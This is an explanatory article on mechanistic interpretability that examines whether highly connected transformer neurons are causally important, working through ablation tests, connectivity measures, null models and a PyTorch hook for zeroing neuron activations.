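# Are highly connected neurons in a transformer causally important? How ablation tests the question

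## Neurons, connections and causal importance

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, does much of its computing in small units called neurons. Weights learned in training connect each neuron to the rest of the model. Some neurons are much more connected than others, meaning that they have larger weights or that their activity rises and falls with that of many other neurons. High connectivity is a reason to suspect that the model depends heavily on a neuron, and some highly connected neurons are indispensable, but connectivity alone does not establish that a neuron is.

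To test whether a particular neuron is causally important, researchers hold its activation at zero while the model runs (zero ablation) and measure how much worse the model performs. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, used a similar intervention on the most highly connected units, or hubs, of the Qwen2.5 language models. Interpreting the results of such a test requires care and some knowledge of what a neuron does.

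### What a neuron adds

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in the preprint *The Hydra Effect*, write the step as

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

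where $z^l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m^l$ is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, while the MLP works on each position by itself. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

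The neurons sit in the MLP, and each has two sets of weights. The neuron multiplies the residual stream by its read weights, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The number that comes out is its activation. The neuron then scales its write weights, a second vector, by the activation and adds the result to the stream. A whole MLP layer is just the sum of these contributions, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a preprint, gives (leaving out bias terms) as

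$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{K}_i)\,\mathbf{V}_i$$

with $\mathbf{K}_i$ for the read weights of neuron $i$, $\mathbf{V}_i$ for its write weights and $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function. To zero neuron $i$ is to strike one term from this sum. Each term is a product, so a very large $\mathbf{V}_i$ counts for nothing on an input where the activation is zero.

Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use a gated version with two read vectors. In the Llama family, the activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\cdot(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$ (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*), where Swish is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The second factor can have either sign, so a gated neuron may add its write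 vector to the stream on one input and subtract it on the next.

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. If zeroing a neuron halves all those probabilities, the loss rises by about 0.69 and the perplexity doubles to 8.

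### Three neurons and a threshold

A neuron is causally necessary if removing it makes the model worse. To make this definition complete, we must specify what replaces the neuron's activation, which inputs we use, and how we measure the model's performance. A very small network shows why examining the weights cannot replace this test.

In a simple example network, three neurons, A, B and C, each add their activation multiplied by their write weight to a single output. The network answers "class 1" if the output exceeds 10 and "class 0" otherwise, and the two classes are equally common. A has a write weight of 4 and an activation of 2 on every input. B has a write weight of 0.5, and its activation is 0 when the true class is 0 and 6 when it is 1. C has the largest write weight, 5, but is never active. The intact network outputs 8 + 0 + 0 = 8 for class 0 and 8 + 3 + 0 = 11 for class 1, so it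 is always right.

| Neuron | Write weight | Activation (class 0 / class 1) | Output once zeroed (class 0 / class 1) | Accuracy once zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 11 | 100% |
| A | 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 50% |
| B | 0.5 | 0 / 6 | 8 / 8 | 50% |

Ranking the neurons by weight puts them in the order C, A, B, but C does nothing and B is as necessary as A. Someone who tested only the best-connected neurons would therefore waste time on C and never test B.

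A and B have the same score for different reasons. B is the only neuron that carries any information about the class, so after zeroing it, no choice of threshold will get the accuracy back above 50%. Zeroing A lowers every output by 8, which puts them all below the threshold, but lowering the threshold from 10 to 2 would fully restore accuracy. Holding A at its average activation instead of zero would not reduce accuracy at all. A is "necessary" under zero ablation, but this does not mean that it helps to tell the classes apart.

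The example is artificial. Trained networks do not usually keep a neuron with a huge weight that never fires, and C might be active on inputs that this test set lacks. But in real models too, a unit's weights can suggest a causal role it doesn't have. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, searched the weights of four language models for units that write words to do with truth or falsity, then tested by intervention which of them supported the models' verdicts on true and false statements. One or two units per model did, and these accounted for a little over half of the total effect. Some of the rest were inert and others pushed against the correct verdict, although their write weights looked just as relevant.

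### Necessary, sufficient, correlated

The converse test is whether some parts are sufficient, meaning that they still do the job when everything else is switched off. In the toy network, A and B are sufficient together but not separately. A alone gives 8 every time, and B alone never gets past 3. Both are necessary, as in an AND gate.

If we add a fourth neuron, D, that is an exact copy of B, the outputs become 8 and 14. Zeroing either B or D changes them to 8 and 11, which are still on the right sides of the threshold, but zeroing both lowers accuracy to 50%. Neither neuron is necessary any more, though either one is sufficient together with A. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, compares this case to an OR gate. Ablating one neuron at a time would show no effect on accuracy for either B or D, and it would be wrong to infer from this that both are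 unimportant.

Something close to this happened in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), a preprint about telling machine-written text from human text. The experimenters took 9,216 activations from BERT, an older language model, and trained a simple classifier (a probe) on them. They also selected small sets of 53 to 92 units that could do the detection. When they replaced the selected units by their averages, the full probe lost between 0.03 and 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for five of the text generators, hardly more than for random sets of the same size. Thousands of other units carried the same information. For one further generator the drop was about 1 point, so the redundancy was not complete. (The damage here is to the probe, which reads BERT from outside. BERT's own behaviour was not at stake.)

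Sometimes both tests come out positive. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), also a preprint, describes six neurons, spread over six layers, that handle the agreement between "an" and a following vowel. To test necessity, the experimenters zeroed the six and compared the result with zeroing six random neurons. To test sufficiency, they zeroed the other MLP neurons in the chosen layers, apart from 17 that are always on. If those layers contribute nothing to the behaviour, any six neurons will look sufficient, so the experimenters also zeroed the layers' neurons with the six included, to check that the behaviour got worse.

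Studies differ on how large an effect ablation must have before a part of the model counts as necessary. The preprint on neuron communities measures how far the model's distribution over next tokens moves. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a preprint on subject-verb agreement, uses a much stricter standard, requiring ablation to reduce the model's preference for the right verb form ("the key is", "the keys are") to nearly zero. A neuron could easily count as necessary under the first standard but not the second.

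Correlation does not measure causal importance either. In the toy network, B's activation tracks the class perfectly and A's does not vary, yet zeroing either neuron lowers performance by the same amount. Activations can also correlate with a distinction but have little effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the extreme case, a direction in activation space that cleanly separates two prompts but that no later component reads, so changing the activations along it has no effect on the output. Similarly, two neurons with similar read weights rise and fall together because they receive the same input, but this does not show whether either influences the other or whether anything downstream uses them.

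### Direct and total effect

The toy network has a single layer, so it doesn't show how ablating a neuron in a transformer changes the output of later layers. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the logit of the correct token, and a later neuron subtracts 2 in response. The direct effect of zeroing the first neuron is measured with the later neuron held at its old value, and the logit falls by 3. The total effect includes the later neuron's response. It no longer subtracts 2, so the logit falls by only 1.

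In the notation McGrath and colleagues take from the theory of causal inference, $do(Z = z')$ means forcing a component $Z$ to the value $z'$, and $Y(u \mid do(\ldots))$ is the output $Y$ on input $u$ after such an intervention. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z', M = m(u))) - Y(u)$$

where $M$ stands for all the other components and $m(u)$ for the values they had in the untouched run. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, since nobody holds the rest of the model still.

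A component's direct effect on a prediction can differ greatly from its total effect. Only a component at the same token position as the prediction can affect it directly. Anything computed at an earlier token has to pass through at least one attention head first. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones. An early neuron can therefore be necessary only because of how later layers use its output, and measuring only how strongly it writes to the logits will miss its importance.

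### From lesions to ablations

Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage neural tissue in a controlled way and see which abilities suffer. For example, ablating the cochlea in newborn cats helped to show that the brain combines the sound from the two ears well before the auditory pathways have matured. Research on language models has kept some of the vocabulary. The preprint *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) calls its masking tests a "neuron lesion experiment".

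In artificial networks, an influential early use of the method was on image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a unit that responds to one class of image matters more than a unit with no clear preference. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

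where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the others. A unit that treats all classes alike scores 0 and one that fires for a single class scores 1. Then they clamped units to zero and recorded the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, which is next to nothing. In a convolutional network for small colour photographs it was −0.428: the more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. In other words, the units that were easiest for a person to interpret were no more important than the rest.

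This result has held up only in part. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews the follow-up work. One group replicated the result, another found that selectivity helps when many units are removed together, and a third found that units tuned to the orientation of edges matter more than others. The review attributes the disagreement to reliance on ablating single units, which redundancy can make misleading. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablation without retraining cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a unit at all, because the network learned its weights with the unit in place. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that class selectivity is important in the early epochs (passes through the training data), which ablating the finished network could not have shown.

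Morcos and colleagues did not rule out that something other than selectivity might predict a unit's importance. In the preprint *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found a candidate in the unit's incoming weights. Their digit classifier had 20 units in its first hidden layer and was right 94.6% of the time. They removed each unit by setting its incoming weights to zero. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points in the worst case and by 1.4 in the mildest they describe. Removing two units together could reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. Across 20 further networks, removal tended to reduce accuracy most for units whose incoming weights had moved further from their random starting distribution during training.

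A unit's causal importance was related to how much its connection weights had changed, at least in this layer of 20 units trained on handwritten digits. How much the weights had changed is not the same as how large they were, and ablations were needed to show that the change was related to importance.

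## Measuring how strongly a neuron is connected

Meyes and colleagues trained their own digit classifiers, so they could compare each unit's final weights with its starting weights. Anyone who downloads a trained transformer usually has only the final weights and any activations they record while running it. Several methods can use this data to rank neurons by how connected they are, and the rankings can differ greatly.

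*A Path Already Walked*, a position paper from a 2026 workshop, sorts measures of connectivity into three types used in neuroscience. Structural connectivity is the wiring, which in a transformer means the weights. Functional connectivity is correlation between activations. Effective connectivity is how much one component influences another. The paper contains no experiments and is mostly useful as a checklist of what a researcher must specify, starting with the unit, to give a word like "hub" a clear meaning.

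### What counts as a unit

Studies of "neurons" examine different units. Zheng and colleagues use the term for residual dimensions, and Pythia-160M has 768 of these per layer. The preprint *Weight Patching* (2026) studies attention heads alongside individual MLP neurons, since both add a vector to the residual stream. Other work studies single weights or whole MLP layers.

This choice determines what an ablation removes. Zeroing one of a neuron's write weights stops that neuron from changing one residual dimension. Zeroing the neuron removes its whole write vector. Zeroing a residual dimension removes what every earlier component has added at that coordinate, so even severe damage to the model is little evidence about any particular MLP neuron.

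How connected a residual dimension looks also depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, one neuron writes (1, 0) and a later one reads with weights (2, 0). The neurons connect only through the first dimension, and the second looks unused. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the write vector is (0.71, 0.71) and the read vector is (1.41, 1.41). The connection between the two neurons is still 2, but both dimensions now look equally well connected.

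Elhage and colleagues leave out the normalisation step that real transformers apply before each read. RMSNorm, the version in many recent models, divides the stream by its root-mean-square size, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that rotations leave this operation intact too. So the architecture does not single out any coordinate, but training might. A few residual dimensions in real models carry massive activations, which is hard to reconcile with the coordinates being interchangeable.

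Connection strength is better defined for MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation that mixed them would generally change the layer's output. The neurons can be reordered without changing the output, as the preprint *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes, but this doesn't affect how strongly any of them is connected. Attention heads lie somewhere in between. What a head writes depends on the product $W_O W_V$ of its output and value matrices, which stays the same if $W_V$ is multiplied by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ by the inverse. The size of either matrix alone is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the head is connected.

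### Reading connectivity from the weights

The simplest structural measures are the norms (lengths) of a neuron's read vector $\mathbf{K}_i$ and write vector $\mathbf{V}_i$, each calculated as the square root of the sum of the vector's squared weights. However, what the neuron does doesn't determine either norm.

Take a neuron that uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its read norm is 5 and its write norm is 1. Multiply all its read weights (and its bias, if it has one) by 10, and its activation becomes 10 times larger on every input. Divide its write weights by 10, and what it adds to the stream is exactly what it was before. The norms are now 50 and 0.1, and the model computes the same function. Ranked by read norm, this neuron could be anywhere on the list. The product of the norms is 5 both times:

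$$\|\mathbf{K}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{V}_i\| = 5 \times 1 = 50 \times 0.1$$

Training influences the factor. A penalty on squared weights, for example, favours equal norms, about 2.24 each here. But two neurons in the same layer are not guaranteed to end up on the same scale, so the product is the safer measure.

Most current language models do not use ReLU, and the trick works differently for them. It fails for GELU, a smoothed ReLU, as the preprint *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes. For example, GELU turns an input of 1 into 0.84, but it turns an input of 10 into 10.0 rather than 8.4. The scale of a GELU neuron's read weights is therefore part of its function, although the rescaling is nearly exact for inputs far from zero, where GELU is very close to ReLU.

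A gated neuron has two read vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$. Doubling $w_{\text{in}}$ and halving the write vector leaves the neuron's output unchanged. The same doesn't hold for $w_{\text{gate}}$, because the gate passes through Swish, and the preprint *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that rescaling the gate alone changes the function. Multiplying the gate weights by 10 makes the gate's output about 14 times larger where the input to Swish was 1, and shrinks it to almost nothing where that input was −1.

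For a gated neuron, the product to use is $\|w_{\text{in}}\|\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|$, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the write vector, with the gate's norm reported separately. The preprint *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) treats the gate as the neuron's input side, which is reasonable for interpreting neurons. But the gate's norm times the write norm would be a poor measure of connection strength, because it changes under a rescaling that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

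The weights also need a correction before anyone computes norms. After RMSNorm divides the stream by its size, it multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Writing $\boldsymbol\gamma$ for the gains and $\odot$ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, the input to the neuron's nonlinear function is

$$\mathbf{K}_i\cdot\left(\boldsymbol\gamma\odot\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{x})}\right) = \frac{(\boldsymbol\gamma\odot\mathbf{K}_i)\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{x})}$$

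The neuron reads from the residual stream through the vector $\boldsymbol\gamma\odot\mathbf{K}_i$. If the stored read weights are 3 and 4 and the gains are 0.1 and 2, the effective weights are 0.3 and 8. The norm rises from 5 to about 8, and the first coordinate, which was almost as large as the second, now contributes little. This vector leaves out the division by $\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{x})$, which varies with the input. All neurons in a layer share the same divisor at a given token, so it does not affect comparisons within the layer, but it can affect comparisons between layers.

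### From one neuron to another

Norms give the total length of a neuron's weights but not which other neurons it reaches. For that, researchers use what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. Because the residual stream is a plain sum, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives the strength of the direct link between them. For two neurons this is the dot product

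$$v_{i\to j} = \mathbf{K}_j\cdot\mathbf{V}_i$$

If neuron $i$ writes (2, 0, 1) and neuron $j$ reads with (1, 5, −1), the virtual weight is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. A third neuron that reads with (0, 40, 0) has a much larger norm, but its virtual weight from neuron $i$ is 0 because it reads only the second coordinate, and neuron $i$ doesn't write to that coordinate.

A gated neuron has two incoming virtual weights from each earlier neuron, one through each read vector. An attention head has three incoming paths, for its queries, keys and values, as Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* They worked with heads and whole MLPs, partly because a graph of individual neurons gets very large. A model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons has 276 pairs of layers and about 4.6 billion virtual weights between neurons, not counting those through the second read vector.

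Adding up the absolute values gives a neuron's node strength:

$$s_i = \sum_{j\ \text{later}} |v_{i\to j}| + \sum_{h\ \text{earlier}} |v_{h\to i}|$$

The first sum is the out-strength, and the second is the in-strength. Without the absolute values, a neuron with one connection of +3 and another of −3 would score the same as a neuron with no connections.

In high dimensions, node strength may improve very little on the write norm, even though it takes account of where the write vector points. If all read and write vectors had length 1 and pointed in random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, two such vectors would have an average absolute dot product of about 0.0125. A neuron in the second of the 24 layers has 90,112 neurons after it, so these accidental overlaps would add up to an out-strength of about 1,120. If ten of the later neurons instead read exactly what this one writes, which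 is the strongest possible connection between unit vectors, its out-strength would rise by about 10, or less than 1%. Doubling the write vector's length would double the out-strength. So unless the real connections are numerous, ranking neurons in a layer by out-strength is close to ranking them by write norm.

This also brings the rescaling problem back. Dividing a ReLU neuron's write weights by 10 divides all its outgoing virtual weights by 10, even if its activation is ten times larger to compensate. One remedy is to multiply each outgoing virtual weight by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation, which gives how much the neuron typically changes its target's input. The result depends on the text used to measure the activations, so it is no longer purely structural.

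Even a correctly scaled virtual weight describes a connection that the model might not use. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that two components can have a large virtual weight between them even if they never interact on real text.

### Correlated activations

Functional connectivity ignores the weights. The researcher runs the model on a text of $T$ tokens and records each neuron's activation at every token, which gives $T$ numbers $a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,T}$ with mean $\bar a_i$. The connection between two neurons is then the Pearson correlation of their series:

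$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_{i,t}-\bar a_i)(a_{j,t}-\bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{i,t}-\bar a_i)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t (a_{j,t}-\bar a_j)^2}}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 doesn't change it, so the ReLU rescaling isn't a problem here.

To get from correlations to a graph, one can keep all of them and add up their absolute values. The preprint *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this and calls the top few per cent of units hubs. Alternatively, one can draw an edge only where the correlation exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and count the edges, which gives the neuron's degree:

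$$k_i = \#\{\,j \neq i : |r_{ij}| > \tau\,\}$$

These two procedures can rank neurons in opposite orders. Suppose one neuron has a correlation of 0.3 with each of 100 others, a second has a correlation of 0.9 with each of five others, and all their other correlations are zero. The first has the higher strength, 30 compared with 4.5. But with a threshold of 0.5, the first has degree 0 and the second has degree 5. A study that reports hubs at a single threshold therefore doesn't show whether they would still be hubs at another.

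Correlation has a more serious weakness, which is that a single token can determine it. Take two neurons whose activations over 100 tokens are independent random noise with variance 1. Neither tells us anything about the other. Then, at one token, add 100 to both. The spike alone contributes

$$100^2 \times \tfrac{1}{100} \times \left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right) = 99$$

to the covariance, and the same amount to each variance, which already had 1 from the noise. The correlation is about 99/100 = 0.99. Delete that one token and the expected correlation is 0.

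If 50 neurons share the spike, each is correlated at about 0.99 with the other 49, and the graph shows a dense group of apparent hubs that share only a spike in 1% of one text. Something like this happens in real language models, which have massive activations at a few fixed tokens. Correlating ranks instead of raw values largely removes the problem. The expected rank correlation for the two noisy series is about 0.03. Dropping the tokens that cause the spikes also works, but the researcher has to look for them first.

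Repeating the measurement on more texts does not remove the effect of a spike that appears in every text. In the vision-language preprint, the hubs of the correlation graph recurred across inputs more reliably than units chosen for their large activations, and most reliably in the middle layers. This is evidence that the hubs are not an accident of one input. It does not show that the units work together on anything, because hubs produced by a spike at the first token of every input would be just as stable.

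### Measuring influence

Effective connectivity asks what happens to one component when something changes another. The direct way to find out is to intervene. Rocchetti (2025), in *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, a preprint, did this for Pythia-14M, a very small language model with six layers of four attention heads each. The units were the heads and MLPs, together with the embedding, which turns each token into its starting vector. She zeroed the output of one component $i$, ran the model again and compared the output $O_j$ of each later component $j$ with its output in the untouched run:

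$$w_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(O_j^{\text{clean}},\ O_j^{\text{ablated}}\right)$$

When the two outputs point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the edge between them has a weight of 0. As the angle between them grows, the cosine falls and the weight rises. Rocchetti counted an edge only if its cosine was below a threshold, and tried six thresholds. Most of the analysis used 0.7, which keeps edges with a weight above 0.3. A component's weighted out-degree is the sum of its outgoing weights.

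She repeated the measurement at 143 points during training, always on the same passage, the opening of a Harry Potter novel cut off in the middle of the name "Dursley". From about 10,000 training steps onwards, the embedding and the first MLP were the main hubs by out-degree. The components with the highest in-degree kept changing.

This measure would not work for MLP neurons. A neuron's output is its activation times a fixed write vector, so the cosine between two of its outputs can only be 1 or −1 (or undefined, if either is zero). A neuron whose activation dropped from 6 to 0.1 would count as unaffected. A measure for neurons would have to record the change in activation.

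The cost is also much higher at that level. A model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons has 98,304 of them. Zeroing each one in turn on 1,000 texts takes 98 million runs, and still gives only total effects, not direct ones. *A Path Already Walked* therefore works through a cheaper substitute based on derivatives. For an upstream component $a$ and a downstream component $b$, it defines

$$EC_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|J_{ba}(x)\|_F^2$$

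Here $J_{ba}(x)$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every number in $b$ with respect to every number in $a$ on input $x$. The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. For two single neurons, the formula reduces to the average of $(\partial a_b/\partial a_a)^2$.

The derivative of a gated neuron shows how this relates to virtual weights. Let $g$ and $u$ be the values that the neuron gets through its two read vectors, so that its activation is $\phi(g)\,u$, with $\phi$ for Swish. If an earlier neuron pushes the stream slightly along its write vector $\mathbf{V}$, the activation changes at the rate

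$$\phi'(g)\,u\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{V}) + \phi(g)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{V})$$

This expression leaves out normalisation. The two brackets are the virtual weights, and the factors multiplying them depend on the input. When the gate is firmly shut, $\phi(g)$ and $\phi'(g)$ are both close to zero, so even a very large virtual weight transmits almost nothing.

The paper calls this a local proxy, not an intervention. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas ablation is often a large change. For example, a neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - a)$ from an earlier activation $a$, which is 5 on every input. The neuron outputs 0 because 3 − 5 is negative, and a small change to $a$ leaves the output at 0. The derivative is therefore zero on every input, and the proxy indicates no connection. Yet ablating $a$ by setting it to zero raises the later neuron's output from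 0 to 3.

Derivatives do not escape the rescaling problem either. The rescaled ReLU neuron from before makes a convenient check on all the measures:

| Measure | Effect of multiplying read weights by 10 and dividing write weights by 10 |
|---|---|
| Read norm | 5 becomes 50 |
| Write norm | 1 becomes 0.1 |
| Product of the norms | stays at 5 |
| Out-strength | divided by 10 |
| In-strength | multiplied by 10 |
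| Correlation with other neurons | none |
| Expected squared Jacobian to a later neuron | divided by 100 |
| Damage to the model from zeroing the neuron | none |

Derivatives with respect to weights are no better. The preprint *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that in gated MLPs, multiplying $w_{\text{in}}$ by a factor and dividing the write vector by the same factor scales their gradients in opposite directions while the output stays the same. Multiplying a derivative by the quantity it is taken with respect to (for example, an activation times its gradient) cancels the factor.

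Using measured interventions to define hubs as the neurons with the most influence comes close to assuming that hubs are causally important. Out-degree in Rocchetti's graph is the sum of the disturbances that zeroing a component causes further along in the model, so it is not surprising if zeroing a component with high out-degree on the same text also worsens the model's prediction. The link is not completely circular, because disturbances can cancel out before they reach the prediction. Rocchetti did not run this comparison, but she did compare the graphs with the logit of the correct token over the course of training.

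Researchers can compute weights and correlations without ablating anything, so it is a real discovery if these measures predict ablation damage. An effective measure does rely on ablation, but it can still be informative if the researcher computes it on some texts, tests importance on others, and shows that it predicts more than the neuron's own ablation effect on the first set of texts does.

### When is a neuron a hub?

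Every graph has a node with the highest degree, so calling that node a hub requires a comparison showing that its degree is unusually high. *A Path Already Walked* proposes that researchers declare a "graph contract": the components that serve as nodes, the rule that turns signed or directed effects into edges, the texts, the behaviour that the graph should predict, and a null model. A null model is a version of the graph that keeps some of its properties and randomises the rest. If the randomised graphs have equally large hubs, the properties that were kept are enough to explain the hubs in the original graph.

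In Rocchetti's graph, for instance, edges run only from earlier to later components. The embedding comes first, so it can have an edge to every head and MLP, while a head in the last layer can have very few outgoing edges. The token's identity also enters the model only through the embedding, so we would expect the embedding to have a high out-degree. Comparison with a null model that preserves the order of the layers would show how much of the embedding's lead in out-degree remains after accounting for its position.

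The choice of null can greatly change how unusual a wiring pattern looks. The preprint *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis of the male Drosophila* (2026) studied the wiring of a fruit fly's central nervous system. It modeled a random walker that moves from nerve cell to nerve cell along the connections, choosing stronger ones more often. In the long run, the walker spends 42% of its time at just 1% of the cells. The figure was 9% when the study randomly reassigned the targets of all connections while keeping the strength of each cell's outgoing connections, which makes the real concentration look extraordinary. But it was 41% when the study shuffled targets only among connections between the same two cell types. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from which cell types connect to which, rather than the exact choice of partner within a type.

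In a transformer, the obvious counterpart of cell type is the layer and the kind of component. A neuron that looks exceptional compared with the rest of the model may be ordinary for its layer.

The null also has to fit the claim. Take the idea that hubs form a "rich club", meaning that they connect to one another more than to the rest. Hubs have many edges, so they will often share one by accident. In a random graph with 1,000 edges, two nodes with 40 edges each have a chance of roughly 40 × 40 / 2,000 = 0.8 of being linked, against 0.0125 for two nodes with five edges each. Finding links between 80% of hub pairs is therefore no evidence of a club. The standard measure divides by what chance would produce,

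$$\Phi_{\text{norm}}(k) = \frac{\Phi(k)}{\Phi_{\text{rand}}(k)}$$

where $\Phi(k)$ is the share of possible edges that exist among nodes with degree above $k$, and $\Phi_{\text{rand}}(k)$ is the same share in random graphs in which every node keeps its degree. In the example the ratio is about 1.

A null model that keeps every degree is right for testing rich clubs, but it cannot show that a neuron's degree is unusually high, because the neuron has the same degree in every scrambled copy. A null that keeps the lengths of the write vectors and randomises their directions could test this. In the model with 4,096 dimensions, out-strength would then vary by only about 3 between neurons with write vectors of length 1. The neuron with ten perfectly aligned readers has an excess of 10, which was hidden by differences in norm but would stand out in this test.

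*A Path Already Walked* makes a falsifiable prediction from the rich-club idea that high-degree heads, neurons or features should connect to one another more than they would in a degree-preserving null, and should overlap with independently identified important components more than expected by chance. The paper also warns that the threshold, the texts, the treatment of direction and the null can each change the answer. A researcher who chooses these after seeing the ablation results has a good chance of finding some graph in which the important neurons are hubs.

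## Running a zero-ablation test

The researcher should fix the connectivity ranking before ablating anything. The test then runs in this order:

1. Rank the neurons by connectivity on one set of texts, and decide how many to remove.
2. Choose the layers and token positions to intervene on.
3. Run the model on new texts with the chosen activations set to zero.
4. Run the intact model on the same texts and take the difference.
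5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with comparison sets of neurons.

### Choosing on one data set, testing on another

Noise alone can make a neuron look important. Suppose 1,000 neurons have no effect on the loss, and a researcher measures each one's effect with a random error of standard deviation 1. The ten highest measurements will average about 2.7. Measured again on new texts, the same ten neurons will average close to 0. Anyone who picks the ten and tests them on the same texts will report an effect that doesn't exist. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping".

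A ranking by connectivity is less prone to this problem than a ranking by damage, and a ranking computed from the weights uses no texts at all. But if someone tries 20 unrelated rankings, none of which predicts damage, there is still a 64% chance that at least one passes a test at the 0.05 level.

In the preprint *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched three language models for neurons that are more active on story-like texts. They picked the neurons using 13,530 short texts that a language model had rated for story-likeness, and used a separate set of 394 texts, rated by people, to measure the damage from ablating them.

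### Where to put the zero

In code, researchers zero activations with a hook, which is a function that the software calls whenever data pass through a chosen part of the model. In the PyTorch library, a forward pre-hook runs before that part does its computation and can hand it a modified input. A neuron's activation is an input to the matrix that holds the write weights (the down-projection), so this is where the hook goes:

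```python
def zero_neurons(module, inputs):
    acts = inputs[0].clone()       # texts x tokens x neurons
    acts[:, 1:, chosen] = 0        # every token except the first
    return (acts,)

intact = loss(model, heldout_texts)
handle = layer.mlp.down_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_neurons)
ablated = loss(model, heldout_texts)
handle.remove()
damage = ablated - intact
```

`chosen` lists the neurons to remove from one layer. If the hubs span several layers, each layer needs its own hook, and all the hooks must be active in the same run.

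The code leaves the first token alone because massive activations often occur there, and ablating a neuron that helps produce one could do great damage for that reason alone. Sparing the first token is a judgement call, so the test is worth running both ways. Ablating the neuron only at the token where the model gives its answer is riskier, because this leaves intact the neuron's effects at earlier tokens, which attention heads carry forward.

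This code is for scoring finished texts. When a model generates text, the software usually passes new tokens through the layers one at a time. The instruction to skip the first entry then skips the only entry, so the neurons are not ablated for any generated token and appear unimportant.

Putting the hook in the wrong place can be just as misleading. Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream holds (5, 1) before an MLP layer with two neurons. One neuron adds (2, 1) and the other adds (1, 1), so the layer outputs (3, 2) and the stream becomes (8, 3).

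| What the researcher sets to zero | Stream after the layer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (8, 3) |
| The first neuron's activation | (6, 2) |
| The first coordinate of the MLP's output | (5, 3) |
| The first residual dimension | (0, 3) |

Zeroing the residual dimension erases even the 5 that was there before the layer ran. It also changes the other dimension after normalization, because the number that RMSNorm divides by falls from 6.04 for (8, 3) to 2.12 for (0, 3). The next layer therefore receives 1.41 in the second coordinate instead of 0.50, almost three times as much. Later layers can also write to the zeroed dimension again, so a study of residual dimensions should state whether it zeroes them once or after every layer.

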